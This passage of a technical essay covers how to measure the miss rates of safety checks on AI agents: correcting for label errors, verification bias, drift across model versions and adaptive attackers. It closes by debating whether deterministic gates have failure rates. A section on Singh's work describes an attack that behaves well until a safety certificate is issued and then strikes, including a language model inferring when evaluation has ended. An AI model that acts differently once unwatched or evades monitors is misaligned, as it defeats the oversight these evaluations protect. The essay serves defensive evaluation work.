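A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't correct wrong labels, a biased choice of what to label or a vague definition of a miss. Test results are also weak evidence of the miss rate after the check or the mix of inputs changes. These errors can easily be larger than the interval, but a tester can often work out whether they make the measured miss rate too high or too low.

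### Wrong labels

If a labeller calls a harmful action harmless, that action drops out of the miss-rate calculation. The miss rate doesn't change as long as this happens equally often to actions the check passed and actions it stopped. Calling a harmless action harmful distorts the miss rate more. The check usually passes harmless actions, correctly, so nearly every mislabelled one counts as a miss.

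Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, and a labeller correctly labels 90% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones. If half of the sample is harmful, the measured miss rate is 11%. If only 1% is harmful, the measured rate is 57%, because more than half of the actions labelled harmful are then harmless, and each one the check lets through counts as a miss.

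The standard correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Let θ be the true share of harmful actions in a collection. Let s be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of harmful actions that get the label "harmful", and t the specificity, the share of harmless actions that get the label "harmless". The share a with the label "harmful" is then

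a = s · θ + (1 − t) · (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (a + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

To correct a miss rate, the tester applies the formula separately to the actions the check passed and the actions it stopped. Suppose a check passes 620 of 1,000 actions and stops 380, and a labeller with s = 0.90 and t = 0.95 calls 65 of the passed actions and 325 of the stopped ones harmful. The raw miss rate is 65/390, or 16.7%. Multiplying the formula by the number of actions gives the corrected counts:

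- passed: (65 − 0.05 · 620) / 0.85 = 40 harmful actions
- stopped: (325 − 0.05 · 380) / 0.85 = 360 harmful actions

The corrected miss rate is 40/400, or 10%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the values of s and t. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected share is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The formula gives a negative share when the assumed false positive rate is higher than the observed positive rate. Edwards and colleagues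 treat a negative share as a sign that the assumed values may not fit the population.

The worked example also assumes that the labeller is equally accurate on passed and stopped actions. This assumption can easily fail when the check and the labeller are both language models, because they may overlook the same harm. Suppose the 40 harmful actions that the labeller gets wrong are the same 40 that the check missed. Only 29 passed actions are then labelled harmful, all of them wrongly. The raw miss rate drops to 7.4% and the corrected rate to slightly below zero, although the check still misses 10% of harmful actions. Measuring s and t separately for passed and stopped actions fixes this, but it requires careful human labels for some of each.

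### Language models as labellers

Testers who need thousands of labels often get them from a language model and label a smaller calibration set by hand. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use Rogan and Gladen's formula to correct the model's raw score with the calibration labels. They simulated a model judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals that included the uncertainty from 200 calibration labels contained it about 95% of the time.

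By the same formula, a judge usually overstates the share of harmful actions when harm is rare. A tester may then do better to spend the human labels directly on the test items. Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge with unlimited free verdicts gives a more precise estimate than labelling a random sample by hand. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal q, their condition amounts to

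θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

If 1% of actions are harmful, q must be at least 99%, and if 0.1% are harmful, it must be at least 99.9%. None of the seven judges tested on comparisons of chatbot answers met the condition, though a judge met it on an easier benchmark.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found some other corrections more precise than Rogan and Gladen's. The simplest alternative starts with the judge's result on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the calibration set. It goes wrong if the two sets contain different shares of harmful items. A judge with s = 0.90 and t = 0.95 labels 47.5% of a half-harmful calibration set harmful, so the correction is +2.5 percentage points. In traffic with 5% harmful actions, the judge labels 9.25% harmful, and the correction worsens the estimate to 11.75%. Rogan and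 Gladen's formula gives 5%. Safety checks are prone to this error because testers usually include a far larger share of harmful items in calibration sets than ordinary traffic contains.

Rogan and Gladen's formula works only if s and t are the same in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when they aren't. The denominator, s + t − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who guesses. If harm is rare and the tester overstates the specificity by one percentage point, the estimated share of harmful items rises by about 1/J points, which is 1.2 points at J = 0.85 and 10 points at J = 0.1.

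J is sometimes low. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one of Fiedler's judges had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. A comparison that used the same calibration for both models ranked the worse one higher, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore advises estimating J for each model before sharing a calibration between them. The same caution applies to a judge that labels the actions of two agents.

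A small calibration set can also leave s and t too uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Its false-positive rate was therefore 3.2% (three errors in 94), with an exact interval of about 0.7% to 9%. If such a judge called 5% of a large collection positive, the corrected share would be 2.2%, but the uncertainty about specificity alone would allow anything from zero to 5%. A judge calibrated like this can't measure the share of harmful actions among thousands of passed ones if the true share is 0.1%.

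### Labelling only what the check stopped

Whether an action gets labeled often depends on the check's result, which causes what epidemiologists call verification bias. Operators investigate the actions the check stops, because somebody has to decide whether to release them, but they rarely look at the ones it lets through. Misses occur only among the passed actions, so the measured miss rate is too low if operators label only a few of these, and 0% if they label none.

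*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan flags 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

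The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that among patients with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who didn't. There would then be 400 · 5/40 = 50 cancers among the patients with normal scans and 100 · 50/75 ≈ 67 among those with flagged scans. The corrected miss rate is 50/117, or 43%. The elusion test in the previous section uses the same arithmetic.

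The correction removes the bias but leaves an unstable estimate. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected miss rate would be 23%. With one cancer it would be 13%, and with none, 0%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study that reported that a test for cervical cancer missed no cases. One missed case among the 122 participants who had the definitive examination would have raised the miss rate to 30%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 patients with 10% verified was about as precise as a study of 100 patients with all verified. Those simulations measured accuracy over all thresholds, but the estimates were imprecise for the same reason, because they depended heavily on a few false negatives.

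The assumption behind the correction can also fail. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the disease rate found among patients with a given test result is unbiased only if that result alone determined who had the definitive examination. If reviewers label only the passed actions that look suspicious, they will find a higher share of harmful actions than exists among all passed actions, and the corrected miss rate will be too high. Selecting passed actions for labeling at random, or at least with known probabilities, avoids this bias.

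When several checks run in sequence, the combination of their verdicts may determine which actions a human reviews. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of Begg and Greenes' method to three screening tests. Applying it to safety checks means sampling actions for human review from every combination of verdicts, including actions that every check passed.

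Checking passed actions against a weaker standard than stopped ones also hides misses. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a test's error rates both look lower than they are when its positive results are checked with a better reference test than its negative results. In one study of lung scans, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination. The researchers counted the others as healthy if no blood clot became apparent later. An operator does much the same by having experts examine every stopped action but counting a passed action as harmless unless somebody complains.

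### Verdicts that neither stop nor allow

Correct labels don't settle what to do with a check that can answer "review" and hand the action to a human. Its real miss rate is

share of harmful actions allowed + share sent to review · share of those that the reviewer approves

The judge recorded as GPT-5.5 has a miss rate of 1.4% if every "review" counts as a catch, which assumes that reviewers approve none of the harmful actions sent to them, and 9.8% if every "review" counts as a miss, which assumes that they approve all of them. If they approved 86%, the share of paid testers in Anthropic's experiment who failed to refuse a dangerous command, the miss rate would be nearly 9%. Reviewers who know that a judge has flagged an action would probably be more careful, but only a test with those reviewers can measure their approval rate.

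Counting "review" as a catch favours checks that often defer to a human. Yang found that five of his conclusions changed depending on whether reviews counted as catches, and each time counting them favoured the judge that deferred most. A judge that sends everything to a human would have a miss rate of 0%. A miss rate that counts reviews as catches should therefore come with the share of ordinary actions that the check sends to review, since those take up the reviewers' time.

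Missing verdicts raise the same problem. Yang tested the checks on 598 risky shell commands from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection. For 40 of them, a platform filter stopped every response from Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang left those 40 out of the comparison and noted that they weren't a random selection. An operator can't leave them out, because each command either runs or doesn't. The 40 count as catches if the system blocks whenever no verdict arrives, and as misses if it allows the action, as the airline gates did after a crash.

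### When the inputs or the model change

Yang's results on RedCode-Exec also show that a miss rate measured on one set of inputs may be a poor predictor of the rate on another. He used fixed versions of three Claude judges and counted reviews as misses. The judges missed between 6% and 13% of his own 560 harmful actions, but between 60% and 73% of the 558 RedCode-Exec shell commands that all three judged. Part of the gap may come from the definition of harm, because RedCode-Exec counts every command as harmful and the judges may define harm differently. Even so, an operator who relied on the lower rates would have greatly underestimated the miss rate on these commands.

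Reweighting by group, as in the previous section, corrects the miss rate when the mix of tested kinds of input changes, but it can't supply a miss rate for a kind of input the test never included.

A new model version can move the rate just as abruptly. Yang collected verdicts on the same actions from two versions of Claude Sonnet, and from one of them twice. Here reviews count as catches:

| Judge | Missed, of 560 harmful | Stopped, of 379 harmless |
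|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first collection | 38 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, second collection | 21 | 76 |

The newer model missed far more than the older one did in either collection, and Yang attributes its high miss count mostly to the version. The two rows for Sonnet 4.6 also differ, although his records give the same version for both. He attributes that difference to the conditions of collection, including the wording of the instructions. A miss rate therefore holds only for the model version, the prompt and the method of presenting actions to the model with which it was measured.

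The operator may not notice such a change, as with the older Claude Opus model that answered some of Yang's requests. The model name in a settings file is often an alias that the provider can point at another model. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls. Operators should record the model name that comes with each response.

#### Fixed reference sets

If the provider doesn't report which model is running, or changes something other than the model, the operator can rerun the check on a fixed set of labelled inputs and should compare the results with the earlier run item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items whose verdict changed. If the check is the same as before, each of these items is equally likely to have switched in either direction, even when the check is a stochastic detector.

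Yang compared new verdicts from a DeepSeek judge with older ones in this way. Among the harmful actions, 13 had changed in one direction and 15 in the other, as one would expect from chance. Among the harmless actions, 16 false alarms had disappeared and 3 had appeared. The probability of a split at least that uneven is

2 · (1 + 19 + 171 + 969) / 2^19 = 0.4%

so the judge had very probably become more lenient towards harmless actions. Yang's prompts weren't identical on the two occasions, so the model version isn't the only possible cause.

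If changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. A reference set can therefore reveal a switch within minutes. It can't reveal new kinds of input, because its own inputs never change, and it stops being useful once developers start tuning the check on it.

#### Continuing samples

The operator has to keep labelling random samples of current traffic, including actions the check passed, to notice changes in the inputs. If the miss rate in these samples rises while results on the reference set stay the same, the inputs have probably changed. If the reference set results change too, the check itself is more likely the cause.

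An operator who tests for a rise in the miss rate every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the rate hasn't changed and the weeks are independent. A running score limits this risk. To detect a rise from an accepted 5% to 15%, the operator starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 3 (0.15/0.05) after each miss and by 0.895 (0.85/0.95) after each catch, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. As long as the miss rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

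After the miss rate rises to 15%, the alarm needs an average of 40 to 50 labelled harmful inputs to go off. Collecting that many could take days at a busy company and years at a small one, because harmful inputs are rare and most labels go to harmless ones.

### Attackers who respond to the check

The miss rate M weights each m(x) by how often x occurs in past traffic, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send. The attacker's success rate can be as high as the largest m(x), regardless of M. That maximum is 5% for check A from the first section, which passes every harmful input 5% of the time, and 100% for check B, which always passes the same 5% of harmful inputs.

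A test with 299 harmful inputs and no misses supports the claim that M is below 1% for the profile the tester sampled. If a check of type B has a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who draws from the same profile needs about 100 tries on average to find an input that passes, and can then reuse it. Attackers who learn from each refusal may need far fewer. Yang warns that no attacker in his tests adapted to the checks, so his rates describe his collections, not the worst case.

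Testers can let skilled people attack the check, see its verdicts and revise their attempts. The result then applies to those attackers and that number of tries, and a more skilled attacker may do much better. Operators can also limit the tries. If check A closes an account after the first stopped action, an attacker gets an average of about 0.05 harmful actions through per account (0.05/0.95). The same rule does little against an attacker who already has an input that passes check B.

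#### Waiting for the certificate

An attacker can also affect the test itself by behaving well until it is over. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) works out how much harm this allows. An evaluator watches a robot or an AI agent over a series of trials and records whether a harmful event happens in each one. When the evidence is good enough, the evaluator issues an irrevocable certificate and stops watching. The attacker can interfere with the system, for example by altering the information it receives, but waits until the certificate is issued.

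Let S₀ be the trial at which an untouched system earns its certificate, n the total number of trials and v the probability of a harmful event under attack. The first theorem states that the waiting attacker causes an average of

v · E[max(n − S₀, 0)]

harmful events after certification. The proof is short. Until the certificate arrives, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would have produced, so certification comes at the same time. Every later trial then has a harmful event with probability v.

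A corollary covers the period of use that the certificate authorises. If this lasts H trials, an untouched system has harmful events at a rate c, and untouched systems earn the certificate with probability at least 1 − γ, then the attacker adds at least

H · (v − c) · (1 − γ)

events. With 1,000 uninspected tasks, an event rate of 50% under attack and 0% without, and a 95% chance of certification, that is 475 events. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number as long as untouched systems still pass it just as often. Singh calculates that ruling out an event rate just one point above a reference of 45% would take about 23,000 trials, compared with the 40 in his robot tests, and the bound would still apply.

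The theorem is consistent with the certificate's statistical guarantee. Under that guarantee, a system with a high event rate throughout the assessment will rarely earn a certificate, but the waiting attacker keeps the rate low during that time. Singh's second theorem concerns a specific rule that adds to a score after each uneventful trial and subtracts from it after each event. If attacks have no lasting effects and no limit on their number, the best possible strategy against this rule is to wait and then attack at full strength, because attacking earlier can only delay the certificate.

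#### What the experiments found

In a simulation of cooperating robots, the harmful event was a command that would bring the robots too close together. Without an attack, this happened in 22.5% of calibration trials. The system received its certificate after three trials without a harmful event, but 34 of the 36 usable trials that followed had one. Other tests of the same strategy produced harmful events in 23 of 30 trials and, in a different task, 14 of 31. Three trials were enough for a certificate because the rule excluded only event rates of 88% or more. Singh used this setting for diagnosis and doesn't propose it as a safety standard.

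The better-controlled experiment used a simulated banking agent from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Singh took 48 assessment histories, all of which had led to a certificate, and continued each one with and without the attack. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 tasks without it. One more task without the attack timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

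In these experiments the attacker could tell when the certificate arrived. Singh also had a language model direct the attack with only a noisy hint, a message that read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. The model's average estimate of the probability that the assessment was over was 7% while it was still running and 74% afterwards. With a random message instead, the figures were 14% and 49%. The hint raised the number of violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run. The evidence for that increase is weaker, because scoring the undefined outcomes against the hypothesis reduces the increase to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

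Singh hasn't released the code or the detailed records with the paper, so other researchers can't yet check the experiments. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, but it assumes that the attacker can exactly reproduce the behaviour of an untouched system and keeps access after the test. Many attackers of a safety check can meet both conditions by not sending any attacks during the test.

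#### Monitoring after certification

The bound disappears if somebody keeps watching and can shut the system down. Singh proposes a running score similar to the one for continuing samples, except that it averages over many possible raised rates instead of testing for a single one. If the score reaches 1/α, the system stops for good. An untouched system that stays at or below the reference rate p₀ then has at most a probability α of being shut down over H trials. For H of at least 8, the number of events above p₀ times the number of trials is never more than

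√( ½ · H · (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)) ) + 1

even if the attacker can see the score. With p₀ = 22.5% and α = 5%, the limit is about 22 events over 100 trials and 257 over 10,000. The possible excess thus shrinks from 22% of trials to 2.6%. A score that tests for only one raised rate gives no such protection, because an attacker can hold the event rate between the reference and the rate it tests for.

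Singh tested the monitor on the banking agent, with an attacker who knew the rule and saw the current score. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per run of 24 tasks, and the monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it shut down 45 of the 48 attacked runs, so the agent completed only about 12 tasks per run on average. The violation rate per completed task fell from 50% to 31%, a much smaller improvement than the drop in violations per run.

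The guarantee holds only if the monitor detects every harmful event, and it doesn't cover irreversible damage done before the alarm. For a safety check, the harmful events are misses, which an operator can find only by labelling actions that the check passed. An operator who labels a random 1% of passed actions will find about 1% of the misses, so an attacker could cause roughly a hundred times as many misses before the alarm as they could if every passed action were labelled.

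## Does a deterministic gate have a failure rate?

Yang found the 13.4% miss rate of his rule layer in the same way as the miss rates of his language-model judges, by counting wrong verdicts on labelled actions. Some software engineers would accept the figures for the judges and reject the one for the rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. A deterministic gate gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input from the same starting state.
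2. So it misses a given harmful input either every time or never.
3. A failure rate describes outcomes that vary between trials under the same conditions.
4. A deterministic gate's outcomes never vary under the same conditions, so it has no failure rate to estimate.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition, so the argument depends on what "the same conditions" means in step 3. If the conditions include the exact input, the conclusion follows. If they include only how inputs arrive, for example "a harmful action drawn at random from next month's traffic", the outcomes vary and the gate has a failure rate. Engineers have argued about this for decades, mostly over aircraft and nuclear reactors.

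### The case against a failure rate

Singpurwalla (1995), in *The failure rate of software*, argued that it generally makes no mathematical sense to speak of software's failure rate. Where it does make sense, he added, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind.

Aviation has traditionally avoided such rates. The avionics software standard DO-178C warns that developing software to one of its levels doesn't give that software a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because RTCA, which publishes the standard, had no confidence in the results of the methods available at the time. That judgement concerns the methods and leaves open whether a rate exists.

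In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out that hardware fails through corrosion, fatigue and variations in manufacturing, and that software has no such mechanisms. Reliability models often treat software execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of success each time. Daniels and Tudor accept the two outcomes but call the constant probability an unwarranted assumption in most cases.

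One example is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it goes back to zero and the program gives a wrong output. A tester who has seen 65,535 correct runs would compute a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 22,000 runs, yet the next run is certain to fail.

Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

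### Failures per hour and failures per demand

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rate". In reliability engineering, a failure rate is usually the number of failures per unit of time, while a probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which a device fails.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that a household fuse must carry ordinary current continuously but break the circuit only on the rare occasions when the current is too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) makes the same distinction for reactor shutdown systems. It uses a probability per demand for failing to shut the reactor down when necessary, and a frequency per year for shutting it down unnecessarily.

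A safety check's miss rate is a probability per demand, so the expected number of misses per week is the miss rate times the number of harmful demands per week. A gate with a miss rate of 1% lets through about one harmful action a year if agents propose two harmful actions a week, and about two a week if they propose 200.

Some objections apply only to rates over time. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested that people who say software cannot fail may mean that it cannot wear out. In that sense they are right, because the same inputs in the same environment will give the same result tomorrow. In the same discussion, Tudor (2015) objected to Ladkin's claim that software has a certain reliability when subject to a certain distribution of inputs. He wrote that the claim leaves out time, which matters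 for a component such as an aircraft wing but not for software. But a probability per demand doesn't involve time, so the absence of ageing is not an argument against it. According to Ladkin (2015), at least two people on the list also rejected rates per demand.

### A fixed program with uncertain inputs

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically. They define a function Corr(d), which depends only on the input d and is 1 if the program's output for d is correct and 0 if it isn't. They add a distribution that gives the relative frequency of each input in use. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that Corr(d) = 0 for an input drawn from this distribution. For harmful inputs to a gate, 1 − Corr(x) is the pass probability m(x), so the probability of failure on demand is the miss rate M.

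If the demands are independent and the failure probability p is constant, the first failure comes on demand number k with probability

P(S = k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) · p

and on average on demand number 1/p. For Yang's rule layer and his mix of actions, that is the seventh or eighth harmful action, although nothing in the rules is random.

#### Filling the urn

For a safety gate, the urn model that Ladkin sets out in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* works like this:

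1. Compare the gate's verdict on each possible input with the verdict that the specification requires. Each input is now a success or a failure for good.
2. Define a trial. The gate starts in its initial state and receives one input, and the tester records whether its verdict was right.
3. For each trial in the gate's history, take a ball, write a serial number on it in blue and the input in red, and make it white for a success or black for a failure. An input that occurred 20 times is on 20 balls.
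4. Draw a ball at random, note its colour, put it back and stir.

Suppose the urn holds 1,000 harmful delete commands. The gate stops the 950 plain ones and misses the 50 encoded ones, so each draw has a 5% chance of giving a black ball. If another agent encodes 300 of every 1,000 delete commands, the chance for its urn is 30%. The gate still gives the same verdict on any given command, but the operational profile is different.

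The construction describes draws from a record of the past. It applies to future demands only if they behave like independent draws from the same population. Real demands often don't, because an agent that has started encoding its commands will probably encode the next one too, so misses come in runs. The long-run share of misses can still be 5% if the mix of inputs is stable, but the binomial interval around an estimate would be too narrow, as it is when test items are related.

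#### What the urn model requires

| Condition | What it means for a safety gate |
|---|---|
| A defined trial | A starting state, one demand and a verdict that is clearly right or wrong |
| A reset state | The gate starts every trial with the same memory, or the tester counts the memory as part of the input |
| Independent demands | A miss on one demand doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next |
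| A stable profile | Future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones |
| Perfect detection of failures | Somebody notices every miss among the recorded trials |

Reactor protection systems can nearly meet these conditions. Demands on them may be a year apart, and the software returns to its initial state after each one. Perfect detection is probably the hardest condition for a safety gate, because people overlook many harmful actions.

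Software with a memory can also qualify. Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating everything the software receives between two restarts as one long input. If a gate remembers what an agent has read during a session, each trial would be a whole session, so a thousand recorded actions might amount to only 20 trials. The method fails if a restart doesn't clear the memory. Their example is the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to use as a source of random numbers.

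They also insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the recorded one, not merely similar. In some programs, a particular input switches on a maintenance mode that disables the normal function. If that input never appears in the records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there in a way that couldn't be predicted from the records.

A change in the profile matters more when the claimed failure rate is lower. If a share ε of demands moves to other inputs, M changes by at most ε, because every m(x) lies between 0 and 1. If one demand in a thousand moves, a miss rate of 13.4% can rise to at most 13.5%, but a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to 11 in 10,000. A small change in the profile can therefore invalidate a claim about a reactor and hardly affect one about a typical safety check. An AI agent's profile, however, can change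 by far more than one demand in a thousand.

### The replies to Daniels and Tudor

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If the program's memory returns to zero before each trial, the counter never overflows. If it doesn't, each trial's result depends on earlier trials, and a Bernoulli process is the wrong model. In his view, the example shows a misuse of the model rather than a flaw in it.

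I think this reply is correct, but it leaves the tester with less evidence. If the counter keeps its value between runs in use, the tester has to define a trial as the whole period between restarts. The 65,535 correct runs are then part of a single unfinished trial, which supports almost no claim about reliability.

If the tester instead treats the counter's value as part of the input and draws it at random, one run in 65,536 fails on average.

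Daniels and Tudor argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour each isn't the same as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin restates this in terms of trials and considers the two practically equivalent. The reset also settles this disagreement, because the two are equivalent if every trial starts from the same state. Without a reset, a million copies that each ran once would never reveal the counter's fault.

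In the leap-year example, the date is an input to the program. The recorded dates are all in the past and the dates of interest are all in the future, so the two profiles share no dates. Ladkin therefore denies that the failure-free hours justify any confidence about 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake not to sample from all the dates on which the software will run.

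A proper sample would be valid but inefficient. A tester who sets the clock to random dates in a four-year cycle needs about 4,400 draws for a 95% chance of including 29 February. Trying all 1,461 dates, or reading the code, would find the fault sooner. Ladkin mentions a usual compromise of separating out the date-dependent part of the software, analysing it without statistics, and using statistics for the rest.

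Inputs that nobody has recognised are a harder problem. Ladkin describes an experiment in which researchers jammed the satellite navigation signals around a ship, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use those signals, but a small component inside relied on them for timing. Daniels and Tudor are right that such dependencies are very difficult to find. A rule gate could have a hidden dependency too, for example through a software library that handles text differently after an update.

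#### What each side concedes

Ladkin agrees that engineers can't simply look up a number of failure-free demands in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 and apply it to their software, and that failures are hard to model if the inputs that trigger them don't arrive at random. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the Bernoulli model doesn't always fit, and that nobody can demonstrate the most extreme levels of reliability before a system enters service.

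Daniels and Tudor also concede that a constant probability of failure may be a reasonable assumption for a software interlock that consists of logical conditions and has no memory. A set of regular expressions applied to the text of a single action is very similar to such an interlock. The simplest safety gates may therefore have a failure probability even by the critics' standards.

Instead of statistics, Daniels and Tudor propose mathematical proof, supported by testing. Tudor's company develops a tool for this kind of verification. They also cite nearly 30 years of airline service in which no aircraft loss was attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements despite being developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument without the numbers. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show how many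 systems reached the required reliability and that following the standard was the reason.

Ladkin also gives a practical reason to keep the statistics. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software predates IEC 61508 and hasn't caused a failure in decades. Under that standard, the company would have to rewrite the software for new safety-critical uses, and the new program would have no record. A case for keeping the old program has to rest on its record.

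### How US nuclear regulation handled the question

The US National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), written as plants were replacing analogue controls with digital ones, acknowledges that software engineers disagree about whether software fails randomly. The council's committee nevertheless agreed that risk assessments could use a failure probability for software.

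The committee reasoned that an analyst who assesses the risk of a whole plant can estimate a failure probability for the software, assume that it always or never fails, or give up probabilistic analysis. It considered the last option impractical. Many analysts who were reluctant to assign software a failure probability left it out of their analysis, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. An uncertain estimate is better than that assumption, especially if the analyst checks how much the result depends on the estimate.

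One committee member, Nancy Leveson, did not agree with the conclusion that assigning failure probabilities to software is much like assigning them to other rare events.

The NRC later had Brookhaven National Laboratory convene a panel of specialists to agree on a philosophical basis for including software failures in risk models. The panel described software failure as basically a deterministic process that people model with probabilities because they don't know all the variables. It concluded that failure rates and probabilities for software are meaningful. But in 2013 the NRC still relied on deterministic engineering criteria to license digital systems, and it saw no consensus on how to model those systems.

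The panel, like Singpurwalla, connects the probability with what the assessor knows. For a safety gate, the two can be separated. Assessors who knew all of the gate's faults and agreed on the operational profile would calculate the same M, so M isn't a matter of opinion. They can still disagree about undiscovered faults and about which profile to expect.

The two industries probably disagree partly because their requirements differ. Some aircraft systems need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no feasible test can confirm. The software in the main protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B had a looser requirement of less than one failure in 1,000 demands, which testers could check.

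### Three meanings of a failure rate

Whether a gate has a failure rate depends on how the input is chosen, and the same is true of a stochastic detector:

| How the input is chosen | Deterministic gate | Stochastic detector |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful input every time | 0 or 1 | m(x), anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| At random from the operational profile | M, the share of harmful demands that fall in its faults | M, the weighted average of m(x) |
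| By an attacker | Undefined until somebody specifies how the attacker chooses | Undefined until somebody specifies how the attacker chooses |

#### Repeating one input

A deterministic gate always gives the same result for the same input, so one run shows how it handles that input. The argument against a failure rate is right in this sense, and this consistency also makes gates attractive. Reddy and colleagues claim that their airline gates guarantee, on every run, that a known forbidden change to the database won't happen. The agent behind the gates is far less consistent. In their tests, a low-cost model completed 29.6% of tasks on a single attempt but only 8.0% on all five attempts. The guarantee doesn't extend to harmful actions that no rule describes.

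*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that policy checks on agents must be deterministic, because otherwise nobody could verify audit logs or state a compliance guarantee. The point about logs is good, since an auditor can replay a deterministic check and compare the verdicts. But a guarantee can also include a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) shows how to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation when some components are detectors that sometimes fail. The bound holds regardless of how the detectors' errors are correlated.

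A deterministic gate can return the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026) proves that an analysis system returns the same result for the same request if the data, permissions, definitions, policy, programs and numerical conventions stay fixed. The paper also acknowledges that the policy can be wrong, in which case the system returns the same wrong result every time.

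#### Drawing inputs from a profile

A deterministic gate has a measurable error rate over an operational profile. *Maat* (2026) describes a deterministic checker for work that AI agents hand to one another. An audit of all 94 times the checker halted work found that 35 (37%) were false alarms. The share varied widely between settings, from 17 of 22 halts in hospital triage to none of 5 in enterprise discovery, which shows how much the checker's performance depended on its inputs. These figures are shares of halts, not of all harmless work, so they aren't false-alarm rates in the usual sense.

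An earlier internal test of the checker found no false alarms. A later version of the project's records lists 11 in a health-insurance benchmark, mostly in two kinds of case where the agent correctly refused a claim but the checker's reference data still contained the payout for a valid one. The checker would repeat these errors on every rerun until somebody corrected the data. The earlier result of zero therefore applied only to the cases in that test, and the checker's determinism gave no reason to expect the same result on new ones.

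#### Letting an attacker choose

If an attacker chooses the input, M no longer predicts how often the gate fails. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a malicious insider who knows which input switches on a maintenance mode could disable the software almost continually, even if that input is rare in normal use.

A failure rate becomes meaningful again once somebody describes the attackers, for example as people with a certain level of skill and 50 tries each, which in effect creates a new operational profile. The weakness of this profile is that attackers can change their behaviour once they know about the gate, whereas the conditions that trigger a reactor shutdown don't change in response to the shutdown system.

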